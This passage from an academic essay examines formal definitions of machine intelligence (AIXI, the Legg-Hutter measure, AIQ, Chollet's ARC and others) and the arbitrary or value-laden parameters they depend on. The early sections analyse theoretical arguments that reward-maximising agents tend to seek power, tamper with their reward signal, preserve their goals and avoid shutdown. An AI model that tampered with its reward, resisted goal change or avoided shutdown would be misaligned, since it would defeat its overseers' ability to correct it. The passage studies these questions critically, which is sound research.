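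Other proposals change the reward source. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats the reward function as a physical part of the system that an agent could modify, and gives design principles for removing the incentive to do so. Cohen and colleagues discuss several remedies, including imitating people and inferring goals from human behaviour, but have concerns about each.

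### Does AIXI maximise empowerment?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that AIXI seeks power for its own sake as well as for reward. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions influence later states. In a deterministic environment, it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in a given number of steps. Over one step, the hub with three exits has an empowerment of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and a final state has zero. Turner and colleagues object that the number of steps is arbitrary, and in one of their examples empowerment depends on whether it is odd or even.

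Hayashi and Takahashi start from Self-AIXI, the agent that predicts its own actions instead of planning them. Their version takes the action a that maximises

Q(a) − λ × ln(π*(a)/ζ(a))

where Q(a) is the action's estimated value, π* is the optimal policy, ζ is the agent's prediction of its own behaviour, and λ is a number that the designer chooses. Their abstract calls the term they reinterpret an established part of Self-AIXI. But they also note that λ = 0 gives the original agent, which has no such term.

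They then derive an identity:

variational empowerment = empowerment − D

Variational empowerment is an approximation to empowerment, and D measures how far ζ differs from π*. As Self-AIXI learns, D tends to zero, and Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that the agent maximises empowerment. But the identity shows only that the approximation improves, not that the agent has a reason to move to states where empowerment itself is high. Suppose A gives a reward of 1 and every other state gives 0. The optimal policy is to go to A, the agent learns to predict that it will go there, and D falls to zero. Variational empowerment is then as high as it can be in A, but that is zero bits, compared with 1.58 at the hub.

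The sign of λ is also a problem, because Hayashi and Takahashi introduce the extra term with a positive λ and later describe λ as negative. Suppose the optimal policy takes action 1 with probability 0.9 and action 2 with probability 0.1, while ζ gives each 0.5. With λ = 1, the term lowers the score of action 1 by about 0.59 and raises that of action 2 by about 1.61, which pushes the agent away from the optimal policy. With λ = −1, it does the reverse. Hayashi and Takahashi add that the term can drop out if the optimal policy always takes the same action in a given situation, as AIXI's does.

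A designer could give an agent a real bonus for empowerment. If A has a reward of 0.9 and the best state behind the hub has 0.6, a far-sighted agent would choose the hub for any bonus above about 0.19 per bit. The agent's preference for power would then come from the bonus, and the theory of AIXI neither requires a bonus nor determines its size.

### From useful to likely

Power can be useful without being worth pursuing. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would help with many goals, but trying to become one takes time and may fail. An argument from instrumental convergence has to include such drawbacks, which depend on what the agent wants. Sharadin adds in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that these arguments also need an account of what it means to promote a goal.

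Gallow considers an agent with randomly sampled desires. In a single choice between two acts, each is equally likely to be the better one. With several stages, the agent is biased towards acts that leave it more choices, as in the hub example. It is also biased towards keeping its desires. Suppose it can later choose between a and b, but would certainly choose a if it changed its desires now. It then compares one outcome with the better of two others. If all three are equally likely to be the best, it keeps its desires with probability 2/3.

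But an act that allows more choices may also be more dangerous, so preferring to keep options open is different from preferring to survive. In Gallow's example, the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a 1 in 6 chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. With at most ten rounds, there are eleven plans, and ten of them begin with pulling the trigger. An agent that was equally likely to adopt any plan would probably play, although it would have only a 16 per cent chance of surviving all ten rounds.

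Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions how the theorems count options. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent must stay forever, doing something harmless such as counting sheep. Turner and colleagues' theorem then implies that agents tend to enter Dreamland. In the hub example, replacing A with nine such states reduces the hub's probability from 3/4 to 1/4, exactly as the skewed reward did.

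If a sensible agent would value nearly identical states alike, then dividing shutdown into nine states should make no difference. But in that case, we can infer little about whether the agent will avoid shutdown from its being a single state. Like the reference machine in AIXI, the list of states is a way of describing the world that affects how much weight each possibility gets.

Thorstad also doubts that permutations show how an agent could easily have turned out. Someone who values helping an old woman at 1 and robbing her at −100 would behave terribly if the two values were swapped, but that does not mean this person could easily have had the swapped values. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may still be hard to find one that does not reward harmful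 power-seeking. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that trained agents tend to seek power for most reward functions to the extent that they optimise the reward function they were trained on.

Thorstad thinks capable systems will learn better values than a random permutation would give them, and cites a conversation in which GPT-4o refused to infect people with tumours to speed up cancer research. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence of how the same system would act as an agent. Thorstad makes a stronger logical point about what power means in these theorems, which is being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. An agent that wants to save the whales can seek power in this sense without disempowering humanity.

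Tarsney defends a more limited version of instrumental convergence. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the situation also extends the agent's influence in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some risk to reach it. Survival often meets the weaker condition, since a living agent can usually do nothing and get the result that its death would have brought. Gallow had objected that defining power as an ability that requires no sacrifice makes the claim that power is useful true but uninteresting. Tarsney answers that the theorem also covers agents that have to sacrifice something for power, as long as the sacrifice is small enough.

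A real choice usually opens some options and closes others, so these conditions seldom hold exactly. Tarsney expects them to be most informative about agents that could gain almost absolute power, which is attractive for nearly any goal. They are much less useful for predicting behavior in a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and requires sacrifices. One agent can also have power without reducing another's. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza would each accept any topping that another proposed, so each has absolute power over the order.

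### What follows from the formalism

Reward maximisation alone implies very little power-seeking. An agent that knows its options never expects to do worse by gaining more of them without giving anything up, but it may be indifferent to the extra ones. Stronger conclusions depend on choices that the formalism leaves open.

| Free parameter | A choice that favours power-seeking | A choice that weakens or reverses it |
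|---|---|---|
| Discount function or horizon | Later rewards count heavily | Only the next reward counts |
| Distribution of reward functions | All states have the same chance of a high reward | States with few options tend to have high rewards |
| Division into states | Shutdown is one state among many | Shutdown is a large network of states |
| Reward range, if the missing probability means death | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 |
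| Reward source | A signal that the agent can alter | A goal that does not depend on such a signal |
| Reference machine, through the prior | Hypotheses under which control brings reward have short programs | A dogmatic prior threatens punishment for seeking control |
| Bonus for empowerment | Large | None |

Whether an agent seeks power depends on the rows in combination. When A's reward is the highest of nine draws, for example, the hub is optimal with probability 1/10 at α = 0 and 1/4 as α approaches 1. A longer horizon still makes the hub more likely to be optimal, but most far-sighted agents in this case go to A.

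## Do practical tests and rival definitions avoid these choices?

No computer can calculate the Legg-Hutter measure, so anyone who wants to score a real agent needs an approximation or a different definition. Approximating it requires choosing a value for every free parameter. A different definition can drop some of them, such as the reference machine or the weighting by simplicity, but then something else has to determine which tasks count and how much.

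### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Shane Legg and Joel Veness turn the measure into a working test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). Their reference machine runs BF, a programming language with eight symbols that move a pointer along a tape, change the number in the current cell, read, write and loop. Every string of these symbols is a valid program, so a computer can generate environments by picking symbols at random until it picks one that marks the end.

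In each cycle, the computer puts the agent's past actions on an input tape and runs the program. The first number that the program writes becomes the reward and the next becomes the observation. The AIQ of a policy π is its average result over N sampled programs:

AIQ(π) = (1/N) × Σ V̂(π, pᵢ)

Here V̂(π, pᵢ) is the reward that the agent earns in one trial with program pᵢ. The formula doesn't need a factor of 2^(−K), because short programs already turn up more often in the sample. The test adds up the weights of all programs that produce an environment, whereas the Legg-Hutter measure counts only the shortest.

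| Free parameter | Setting in the AIQ test |
|---|---|
| Reference machine | BF, with an extra instruction that writes a random symbol |
| Environment class | Programs that read input, write output and finish every cycle within 1,000 steps |
| Action and percept spaces | Five symbols in the standard version |
| Discount function or horizon | No discounting, and a fixed episode length |
| Reward range | −100 to 100 |
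| Missing percepts | The test discards the program |

Legg and Veness considered geometric discounting but found it inefficient, because it gives the least weight to the later cycles, when the agent has learned the most. In their test, the first bit of each program determines whether its rewards change sign, and they run every program with both values of that bit. An agent that ignores its rewards therefore scores 0, as it does on the symmetric machines that Alexander and Hutter described ten years later.

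The sampling gives a lot of weight to very small environments. Almost 40 per cent of the programs have ten symbols or fewer. Legg and Veness found that programs with fewer than five symbols were not very interesting, and they could not understand many of those with 30.

### Do the rankings hold?

Legg and Veness tested six agents. Random picks actions at random, and Freq usually picks the action with the highest average reward so far. Q(0), Q(λ) and HLQ(λ) use versions of Q-learning, a standard method of estimating what each action is worth, and HLQ(λ) also adjusts its own learning rate. The sixth agent, MC-AIXI, is a computable approximation of AIXI.

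In episodes of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked in that order, with Random scoring 0 and MC-AIXI scoring highest. Legg and Veness plot the five learning agents' scores on a chart that runs from 35 to 60, but don't give exact figures. In shorter episodes, every learning agent scored lower, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because its complex model of the world takes longer to learn. The other agents kept their order. Episode length therefore affects whether the approximation of AIXI counts as the most intelligent agent in the test.

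Legg and Veness also varied the number of symbols, the size of the observations, the order of reward and observation on the tape, and the computing limit. They report that the results stayed qualitatively the same. These were all small changes to a single machine, and they describe that machine as one data point for their belief that simple, natural machines give sensible results.

In *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, Vadinský (2016) repeated the experiments with new samples of programs. The table gives the difference between each agent's best scores in the replication and the original.

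| Agent | Difference at 1,000 cycles | Difference at 100,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Freq | −0.1 ± 0.6 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| Q(0) | 0.0 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| Q(λ) | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| HLQ(λ) | −0.5 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| MC-AIXI | 3.5 ± 1.8 | −4.3 ± 1.8 |

The agents' best scores ranked in the same order as in the original. MC-AIXI's scores differed most, but Legg and Veness had not published the settings they used for it.

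The number of symbols mattered more than Legg and Veness had reported. When Vadinský changed it from 5 to 2, 10 or 20, the agents' ranking changed. Scores fell as the number of actions grew, except for Freq's, and MC-AIXI's fell the most. This may be because the agents' settings suited five symbols too well. If so, the change in ranking may reflect tuning more than intelligence, but a test can only score an agent together with its settings.

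Those settings greatly affected the scores. Vadinský tested 840 versions of MC-AIXI in episodes of 100,000 cycles. Versions that planned only one cycle ahead averaged 39.8 points, and those that planned two to five cycles ahead averaged 49.5. The worst group, which combined a one-cycle horizon with constant exploration and a large memory, averaged 26.8, compared with 51.9 for the best.

*Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (Vadinský, 2018) concludes that the test seems reliable but depends on the reference machine and is sensitive to its settings. Training time mattered again when *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* compared Q-learning with two deep reinforcement learning methods. The methods' highest scores were similar after enough training but differed greatly when training was short.

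### Hibbard's case for bias

Legg and Veness call dependence on the reference machine perhaps the most worrying problem with the universal measure, and credit the computer scientist Bill Hibbard with pointing it out. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008), Hibbard proves that for any environment there is a universal machine on which that environment determines almost the whole score.

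Suppose the environment is chess. On Hibbard's machine, the single bit 1 is a complete program for chess. A program that starts with one to ten 0s followed by a 1 never halts. If a program starts with eleven 0s, the machine runs the rest of it as an ordinary machine would. Chess then has a weight of 1/2, and all other environments together have less than 0.001. A perfect chess player that fails at everything else scores at least 0.5, while an agent perfect at everything except chess scores below 0.001.

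Giving every environment the same weight would remove this bias, but a fixed total weight cannot be divided equally among infinitely many environments. Hibbard therefore replaces Turing machines with all finite-state machines that have between L and H states. In each machine, the current state and the agent's action determine the next state, the observation and the reward. Hibbard assigns a weight to each number of states and divides it equally among the machines with that many states.

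He then proves that if no machine can return to a state it has left, every agent has the same score, the average of the permitted rewards. Suppose two machines differ only in the reward for one action in one state, which is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. An agent behaves identically in both until it reaches that state, and it can take the action there only once, so its average reward for doing so is 1/2. Every machine has such a partner for every reward it could give. Past rewards therefore provide no information about future ones, so an agent cannot raise its score by learning.

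This is a version of the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that all search methods perform equally well on average over all finite problems. It depends on states never repeating. Suppose a machine has only one state and two actions, each with a fixed reward of 0 or 1. There are four such machines. Over two cycles, an agent that always takes the same action earns an average of 0.5 per cycle. An agent that repeats a successful action and switches after a failure averages 0.5 in the first cycle and 0.75 in the second. Equal weights can thus distinguish between agents, but only because an environment with repeating states already has a pattern that an agent can learn.

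Hibbard argues that the condition holds in the physical world, where the second law of thermodynamics prevents the exact state of the universe from recurring. People still learn because they recognise situations that resemble earlier ones. A useful measure therefore has to favour environments where past experience helps predict the future, and someone has to choose which kind of resemblance counts.

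### Hibbard's alternatives

The finite model removes the reference machine and lets a designer give complex environments more weight than simple ones. Hibbard thinks there is a case for this because Occam's razor favours short programs as answers, but the programs in an intelligence test are questions, and longer ones tend to be harder. But the designer has to choose L, H, the weight for each size and the number of cycles allowed. The model also counts two machines separately if they behave identically but have different internal states, which gives extra weight to behaviour that many machines share.

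Since equal weights lead to the no-free-lunch result, Hibbard revises the model so that environments are programs in an ordinary programming language, with a minimum and maximum length. The minimum keeps a few very short programs from dominating the score. Actions and observations are numbers, because small changes in a number often have small effects, which lets an agent generalise from similar cases. Hibbard says this is meant to make the environments more like the physical world. The revised model replaces an abstract universal machine with a particular language, its numerical operations and two length limits.

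In 2011 Hibbard proposed a measure with no weighted sum over environments. An agent tries to predict a sequence while a competitor tries to make it fail, and the agent counts as more intelligent if it can defeat competitors whose running times grow faster. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) calls Hibbard's way of measuring growth "somewhat arbitrary" and surveys others. The choice of scale affects which running times count as different. For example, 2n² is greater than n² for every n, but the standard notation for growth rates ignores constant factors and puts them in the same class. Hibbard's measure therefore still requires a choice of game and of growth scale.

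### A test that can stop at any time

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) propose an "anytime" test. An examiner can stop it at any point, and it becomes more accurate the longer it runs. It begins with short trials in simple environments. The trials get longer, and the environments get harder when the agent does well and easier when it does badly. The score is based on average reward, with environments balanced so that random behaviour earns 0.

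To judge how complex an environment is, the test uses a computable relative of Kolmogorov complexity, which Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012), in *The anYnt Project Intelligence Test*, also use:

Kt(x) = min { ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p) : U(p) = x }

where t(p) is the number of steps that program p takes. A 20-bit program that runs for a million steps costs about 40, and a 30-bit program that runs for 32 steps costs 35, so the longer program is the simpler one by this standard. The time penalty means that a computer can find Kt by searching, without having to solve the halting problem. But the reference machine, U, is still in the formula, and it now determines running times as well as lengths. The designer must also fix how quickly the difficulty changes.

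A defender can reply that adapting the difficulty makes these choices less important. A capable agent soon moves past the simplest environments, so a machine that gives one of them a very short program affects the agent's score less than it would in the Legg-Hutter measure. This reply answers the problem of Hibbard's chess machine, but the order of the harder environments can also differ between machines.

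Legg and Veness describe early trials of related tests in which people did no better than simple Q-learning in small environments of three, six or nine states. They suspect that the environments' random patterns suited algorithms better than people. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo report that such tests may distinguish between agents of the same kind but do not place humans and machines on a correct scale. One suggested remedy is to include other agents in the environments, so that the test also covers social intelligence. But calling the scale incorrect assumes a view of how people and simple algorithms should rank, so the researchers are using that view to decide which environments belong in the test.

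### Goertzel's separate goals

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel responded to the Legg-Hutter measure in 2010 with a definition of "pragmatic general intelligence", which Vadinský summarises. With w for the weight of a goal, it is

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × w(g, μ) × V(π, μ, g, T)

The sum runs over environments μ, goals g and time intervals T. Here ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ, w(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment, and V is the expected reward for pursuing the goal during the interval.

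In the Legg-Hutter measure, chess that rewards winning and chess that rewards losing are separate environments. Their programs are almost the same length, so their weights are similar. Goertzel's formula lets a designer keep the weight of chess but give the goal of losing a weight near zero. The designer can also base the environment weights, ν, on how often an agent will meet each environment, which removes the need for a reference machine.

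Goertzel adds an efficient version, which accounts for the computing resources an agent uses. If we simply divide the agent's score by those resources, an agent that scores 0.6 with 100 units of computing ranks below one that scores 0.5 with 10, since 0.006 is less than 0.05. Someone has to decide whether the units measure time, memory or energy. A third notion, intellectual breadth, describes the range of goals, environments and intervals in which an agent is intelligent.

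Goertzel's formula has more free parameters than the Legg-Hutter measure, but he makes the choice openly, so the criticism that he only moves it elsewhere hardly applies. On this view, intelligence is always relative to a context, and a definition should specify that context. Two people who specify different contexts will get different scores, and neither score will measure intelligence in general.

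### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring skill alone, because a designer can buy skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already has into new skills:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ P(C) × GD / (P + E)]

Here ω is the value someone places on a task, and θ is the skill level required. The sum runs over curricula C, the possible courses of training that lead to that level, each with probability P(C). GD is the generalisation difficulty, which measures how far the task goes beyond the training. P is the relevant prior knowledge the system started with, and E is the relevant experience it gained.

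Suppose two systems reach the same skill in a task with ω = 1, θ = 1 and GD = 0.5, with only one possible curriculum. System A started with P = 0.1 and needed E = 0.4, so it scores 0.5/0.5 = 1. System B started with P = 0.4 and needed E = 0.6, so it scores 0.5/1 = 0.5. On a second task, A scores 0.2 and B scores 0.9, so B has the higher average, 0.7 to 0.6. Doubling the first task's value, ω, to 2 puts A ahead, 1.1 to 0.95.

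Chollet's definition avoids averaging over all computable environments, but it needs a list of tasks, a value for each task and an estimate of every system's priors. It also depends on the choice of reference machine, because it defines generalization difficulty (GD), priors (P) and experience (E) through algorithmic complexity. Since these quantities are ratios, changing the machine has little effect on them when the solutions are long and a short program can translate between the two machines.

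His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), fixes the priors explicitly. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks are meant to require only knowledge that people acquire very early: that objects persist, that agents pursue goals, and basic counting and geometry. Chollet's best reply to the charge that he has merely relocated the choice is that no system is intelligent at everything, so a test always has a scope. Stating human priors makes a comparison between people and machines fairer than leaving them unstated. With this reply he justifies a human scope for a test of human-like intelligence, and gives up the claim to cover every possible kind of mind.

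### Bennett's weak hypotheses

Michael Timothy Bennett (2023) rejects the preference for short programs. In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, he proposes choosing the weakest hypothesis that fits the data, meaning the one that is compatible with the most statements in a given language:

weakness(h) = number of statements in h's extension

The extension of h consists of all the statements that include h. Suppose the data leave ten statements open, and the full task may include any combination of them. A hypothesis generalises if its extension covers every statement in that combination. If hypothesis A covers eight of the ten, it generalises to 2^8 of the 2^10 possible tasks, or 1/4. If B covers four, it generalises to only 1/64. Bennett proves that, when every task is equally likely, any rule that does better on some task than choosing the weakest hypothesis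 (the one with the largest extension) does worse on another. In his experiments with binary arithmetic, weak hypotheses generalised between 1.1 and 5 times as often as short ones.

The choice of language still matters, although the length of a hypothesis no longer does. Suppose two of B's four statements lie outside A's extension, and another language divides each of these two into five more specific ones. There are then 18 open statements, of which A still covers eight and B now covers twelve. This makes B the weaker hypothesis, and it generalises to 1/64 of the tasks while A generalises to 1/1,024. Dividing shutdown into many states had the same effect in Thorstad's Dreamland example.

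Bennett argues in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2024) that AIXI's reference machine is an interpreter between a disembodied program and the world, which makes claims about the program's performance subjective. In his own formalism, the agent is part of the environment, and its body and surroundings determine the language it can use. If that is right, the vocabulary is a physical fact to discover. But the theorist still has to decide how to describe the body in the formalism, and the optimality proof still requires all tasks to be equally likely.

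| Definition | What it removes or weakens | What someone has to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Hibbard's finite model | Universal machine, fixed preference for simplicity | Number of states, weight of each size, time limit |
| Hibbard's revised model | Domination by a few very short programs | Programming language, length limits, numerical operations |
| Hibbard's prediction game | Weights on environments | The game and the scale of growth rates |
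| Anytime test | Incomputable complexity, fixed level of difficulty | Reference machine, cost of computing time, rule for changing difficulty |
| Goertzel | Weighting by program length alone | Weights of environments and goals, time intervals, resource units |
| Chollet | Average over all computable environments | List and value of tasks, priors, training |
| Bennett | Preference for short programs | Language and distribution of tasks |

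### Ten equal domains

A recent definition uses no theory of computation at all. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten cognitive domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model that psychologists developed from the results of human intelligence tests. Each domain contributes up to 10 points:

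AGI score = Σ (1/10) × score in domain d

They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, which newer models have since overtaken.

| Domain | GPT-4, out of 10 | GPT-5, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
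| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Equal weights are meant to reward breadth, but they are still weights. The next table recalculates both totals under three other schemes.

| Weighting | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal domains | 27% | 57% |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics count 20% each, the rest share 40% | 41% | 74% |
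| The three memory domains count 20% each, the rest share 40% | 24% | 44% |
| Memory storage and retrieval form one domain, with nine equal domains | 28% | 61% |

GPT-5's total differs by 30 points between the second and third rows, as much as the gap between the two models under equal weights. Although the last row treats no ability as more important than another, merging two domains changes the result, and some versions of Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory treat storage and retrieval as a single ability. If we multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, both models would score 0, because neither can store new long-term memories.

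Pereyda (2025) proposes correcting for such effects by measuring how complex and how similar a benchmark's domains are. This would reduce the influence of two domains that test almost the same thing, but it requires a measure of similarity. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a total score can hide a crippling weakness, such as having no long-term memory storage. They publish the score for each domain, so readers can apply their own weights.

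The ranking of these two models is much more robust than their totals. GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal over all computable environments, so the Legg-Hutter measure can never provide such a comparison. One agent can beat another under every weighting only after someone has narrowed the list of tests.

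## Do these choices carry values?

Before anyone can run or score an agent, someone has to choose a reference machine, a discount function and a reward, and often a list of tests. The results so far support two claims about these choices. Most free parameters have influence, since changing them changes what an agent does or how it scores. Many settings are also arbitrary, since neither the theory nor any evidence determines them. Neither claim establishes that a setting expresses a value, meaning a judgement about what matters.

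### Influence, arbitrariness and value

A forecast of an 80 per cent chance of rain may decide whether organisers cancel a concert, but it is a claim about the weather and doesn't express a value. The choice of which side of the road drivers must keep to is arbitrary, since little besides custom favours the left or the right, but it doesn't express a view about what matters either.

Even a choice with both features may not express a value. On Leike and Hutter's indifference machine, every policy has the same expected reward, so the tie-breaking rule, which the theory leaves open, determines everything AIXI does during its lifetime. But a rule that picks the alphabetically first action doesn't treat that action as better than the others.

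One test of whether a choice expresses a value is whether two designers who agree about every relevant fact, including what the agent will do under each setting, could still have reason to choose differently because one outcome matters more than another. Disagreements only about names or convenience don't count. The result can vary from case to case. For example, an engineer who knows that action 0 opens a valve and action 1 closes it might choose the tie-breaking rule to keep the valve shut, which would be a value judgement.

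The test depends on what could justify a setting, so the designer's state of mind doesn't matter. Someone who copies α = 0.99 from a textbook may have no opinion about the future, but the agent will still trade early rewards for later ones at that rate.

### Trading belief for concern

The prior is the hardest parameter to test. Designers who agree on all the evidence may still assign different starting weights, and an agent's behaviour doesn't reveal whether its weights represent beliefs.

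Let w(ν) be the starting weight of environment ν. AIXI maximises the sum of w(ν) × V(π, ν) over all environments. Suppose that an agent also cares more about what happens in some environments than in others, and let c(ν) be a positive number that measures this concern. The agent then maximises

Σ w(ν) × c(ν) × V(π, ν)

Only the product of w and c affects the ranking of policies. Doubling an environment's prior weight therefore has the same effect on the agent's choices as caring twice as much about outcomes there. (Dividing the products by their sum, if it is finite, turns them back into weights that add up to one, and doesn't change the ranking.)

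This exchange survives learning. After a history h, Bayes' rule multiplies each prior weight by ν(h), the probability that ν gave to the percepts in h. Apart from a factor common to all environments, the agent's weights become

w(ν) × ν(h) × c(ν)

A second agent that started with w × c as its prior and cared equally about every environment would get the same product, so the two agents would act the same way given any sequence of percepts.

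The agent with two levers illustrates this. The left lever gives 0.6 in both environments, and the right lever gives 1 in Rich and 0 in Poor. The values below are scaled so that the combined weights add up to 1.

| Prior odds, Rich to Poor | Concern, Rich to Poor | Value of the left lever | Value of trying the right lever | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1 to 1 | 0.600 | 0.632 | Right |
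| 1 to 8 | 1 to 1 | 0.600 | 0.591 | Left |
| 1 to 8 | 2 to 1 | 0.600 | 0.632 | Right |

The agents in the first and last rows disagree about how likely Rich is, but they make the same choice now and after every possible observation.

Concern differs from a larger reward. If both levers gave double the reward in Rich, the left lever would give 1.2 there and 0.6 in Poor, so one safe pull would reveal the environment. Concern multiplies the utility of the outcome without changing the percepts, and it depends on the environment itself. Even Wyeth and Hutter's generalised AIXI has no separate place for it, because its utility function takes only the history as input, and two environments can produce the same history. The exchange therefore offers a second way to interpret the weights AIXI already has.

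For the Legg-Hutter measure, the second interpretation is arguably more natural. An evaluator who calculates Υ adds up an agent's results from all environments, as an examiner adds up marks, with 2^(−K(μ)) as the marks available in environment μ. The evaluator need not be uncertain about which environment the agent is in. Genewein and colleagues mention favouring tasks of "current and future human interest", and giving tasks more weight because people care about them is a judgement about what matters.

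### Why choices do not reveal beliefs

Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage hoped to identify people's beliefs from the bets they accept. Savage proved that if someone's choices satisfy certain axioms, a utility function and a set of probabilities together represent those choices. But the probabilities are unique only if we assume that a payoff is worth the same to the person in every state of the world.

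Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains the difficulty with an exchange-rate example that goes back to Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990). Suppose that a euro will be worth one dollar if some event E occurs and two dollars if it doesn't. A person is indifferent between winning $200 if E occurs and winning $200 if it doesn't. An observer who assumes that a dollar is equally valuable to this person either way infers that E has a probability of 1/2. But $200 is €200 if E occurs and only €100 if it doesn't, so an observer who assumes that a euro is equally valuable either way infers a probability of 1/3, yet predicts the same choices as the first observer.

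Many decision theorists think that choices can reveal beliefs only if the person can influence which state comes about. Baccelli rejects this view and argues that the problem is less severe for people who don't maximise expected utility. Neither condition holds for AIXI, because it maximises expected utility and its actions can affect what happens within an environment but not which environment it is in.

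Another solution, which Baccelli attributes to Robert Nau, is to treat belief as a basic concept and rely on what people say they believe. With AIXI we can instead read the prior directly from the definition, but this gives only the number 2^(−K(ν)), which could represent belief, concern or a product of the two.

### Does evidence separate them?

An obvious reply is that beliefs, unlike concern, should follow the evidence. Someone who learns that a distant village was never flooded should stop believing in the flood, but has no reason to care less about flood victims. Beliefs can also be wrong in a way that tastes cannot. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, imagines someone who assigns a 50 per cent chance to Bigfoot being in the next room. That seems to be a mistake, unlike preferring chocolate to vanilla.

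The reply works when there is evidence about how environments arise. If a factory builds one Rich machine for every eight Poor ones, the correct prior odds are 1 to 8, and an agent that knows this but acts on odds of 1 to 4 must care more about Rich. But each of AIXI's hypotheses covers everything the agent could ever observe, including any factory and its records. All the evidence enters through ν(h), and none through the starting weight. The reply shows that belief and concern are different attitudes, but not which of them the starting weight represents.

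Matolcsi also tries to define probabilities by betting odds and finds that values keep affecting the answer. Bets for money give misleading odds on hyperinflation, because ten dollars would be worth very little if it happened. Bets for pleasant experiences avoid that problem but have another, which the Sleeping Beauty puzzle illustrates. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. Each time she wakes, she chooses between getting a chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below p. Her probability of heads is the value of p at which she is indifferent between the two.

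If two identical chocolates, both forgotten, are twice as good as one, then

1/2 = 1/2 × p + 1/2 × 2p

and p is 1/3. If having the same experience twice is no better than having it once, only the chance of at least one chocolate matters:

1/2 = 1/2 × p + 1/2 × (1 − (1 − p)²)

This gives p ≈ 0.382, so Beauty's probability depends on how she values repeated experiences. Matolcsi finds it cleaner to bet on whether a happy planet appears somewhere far away, which gives sensible odds for rain. But the odds that we live in a simulation would depend on whether the planet appears inside or outside the simulation.

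### Probability as a measure of caring

The computer engineer Wei Dai accepts that values are involved. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai considers four things that the weights on possible worlds could represent: beliefs about which world is real, beliefs about which of many real worlds one is in, how real each world is, or how much one cares about each. All four seem arbitrary, but Dai leans towards the last because people are "allowed" to have arbitrary values.

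A commenter objected that if no fact determines the prior, wishful thinking would be justified, since people could give all the weight to worlds where everything turns out well. Dai replied that people also care about the other worlds and want to make decisions that improve them. Dai then asked the commenter to imagine a conclusive proof that all possible worlds are real. Someone who still wouldn't spend all their money on lottery tickets already cares more about simple worlds. This explains why most people don't have a wishful prior, but it gives someone who does have one no reason to change it.

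*PSA*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, summarises the dispute and finds both sides unsatisfying. It calls the caring view "a bit unmotivated", arguing that probabilities shouldn't depend entirely on preferences. But an objective simplicity prior can imply strange preferences too. Some versions weight each observer by the length of a program that describes the laws of nature and then locates the observer. If one person's location takes 10 fewer bits to describe than another's, that person gets 1,024 times the weight. An agent that used these weights for decisions would care more about people whose locations are simpler to describe.

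The post suggests adding up all possibilities without weights, using numbers for which infinity plus one is greater than infinity. The author concedes that the total would depend on the order of addition, and that the only principled order may come from a universal Turing machine. The total would then still depend on which machine is chosen.

### The ethics of time

For the discount function, the test can draw on a long debate in economics. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save, and assumed that later enjoyments count as much as earlier ones. He called discounting them "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on "weakness of the imagination", although he included a discount rate in later parts of the paper. His example was a rate of about 0.7 per cent a year, which halves the value of an enjoyment for each century it is delayed.

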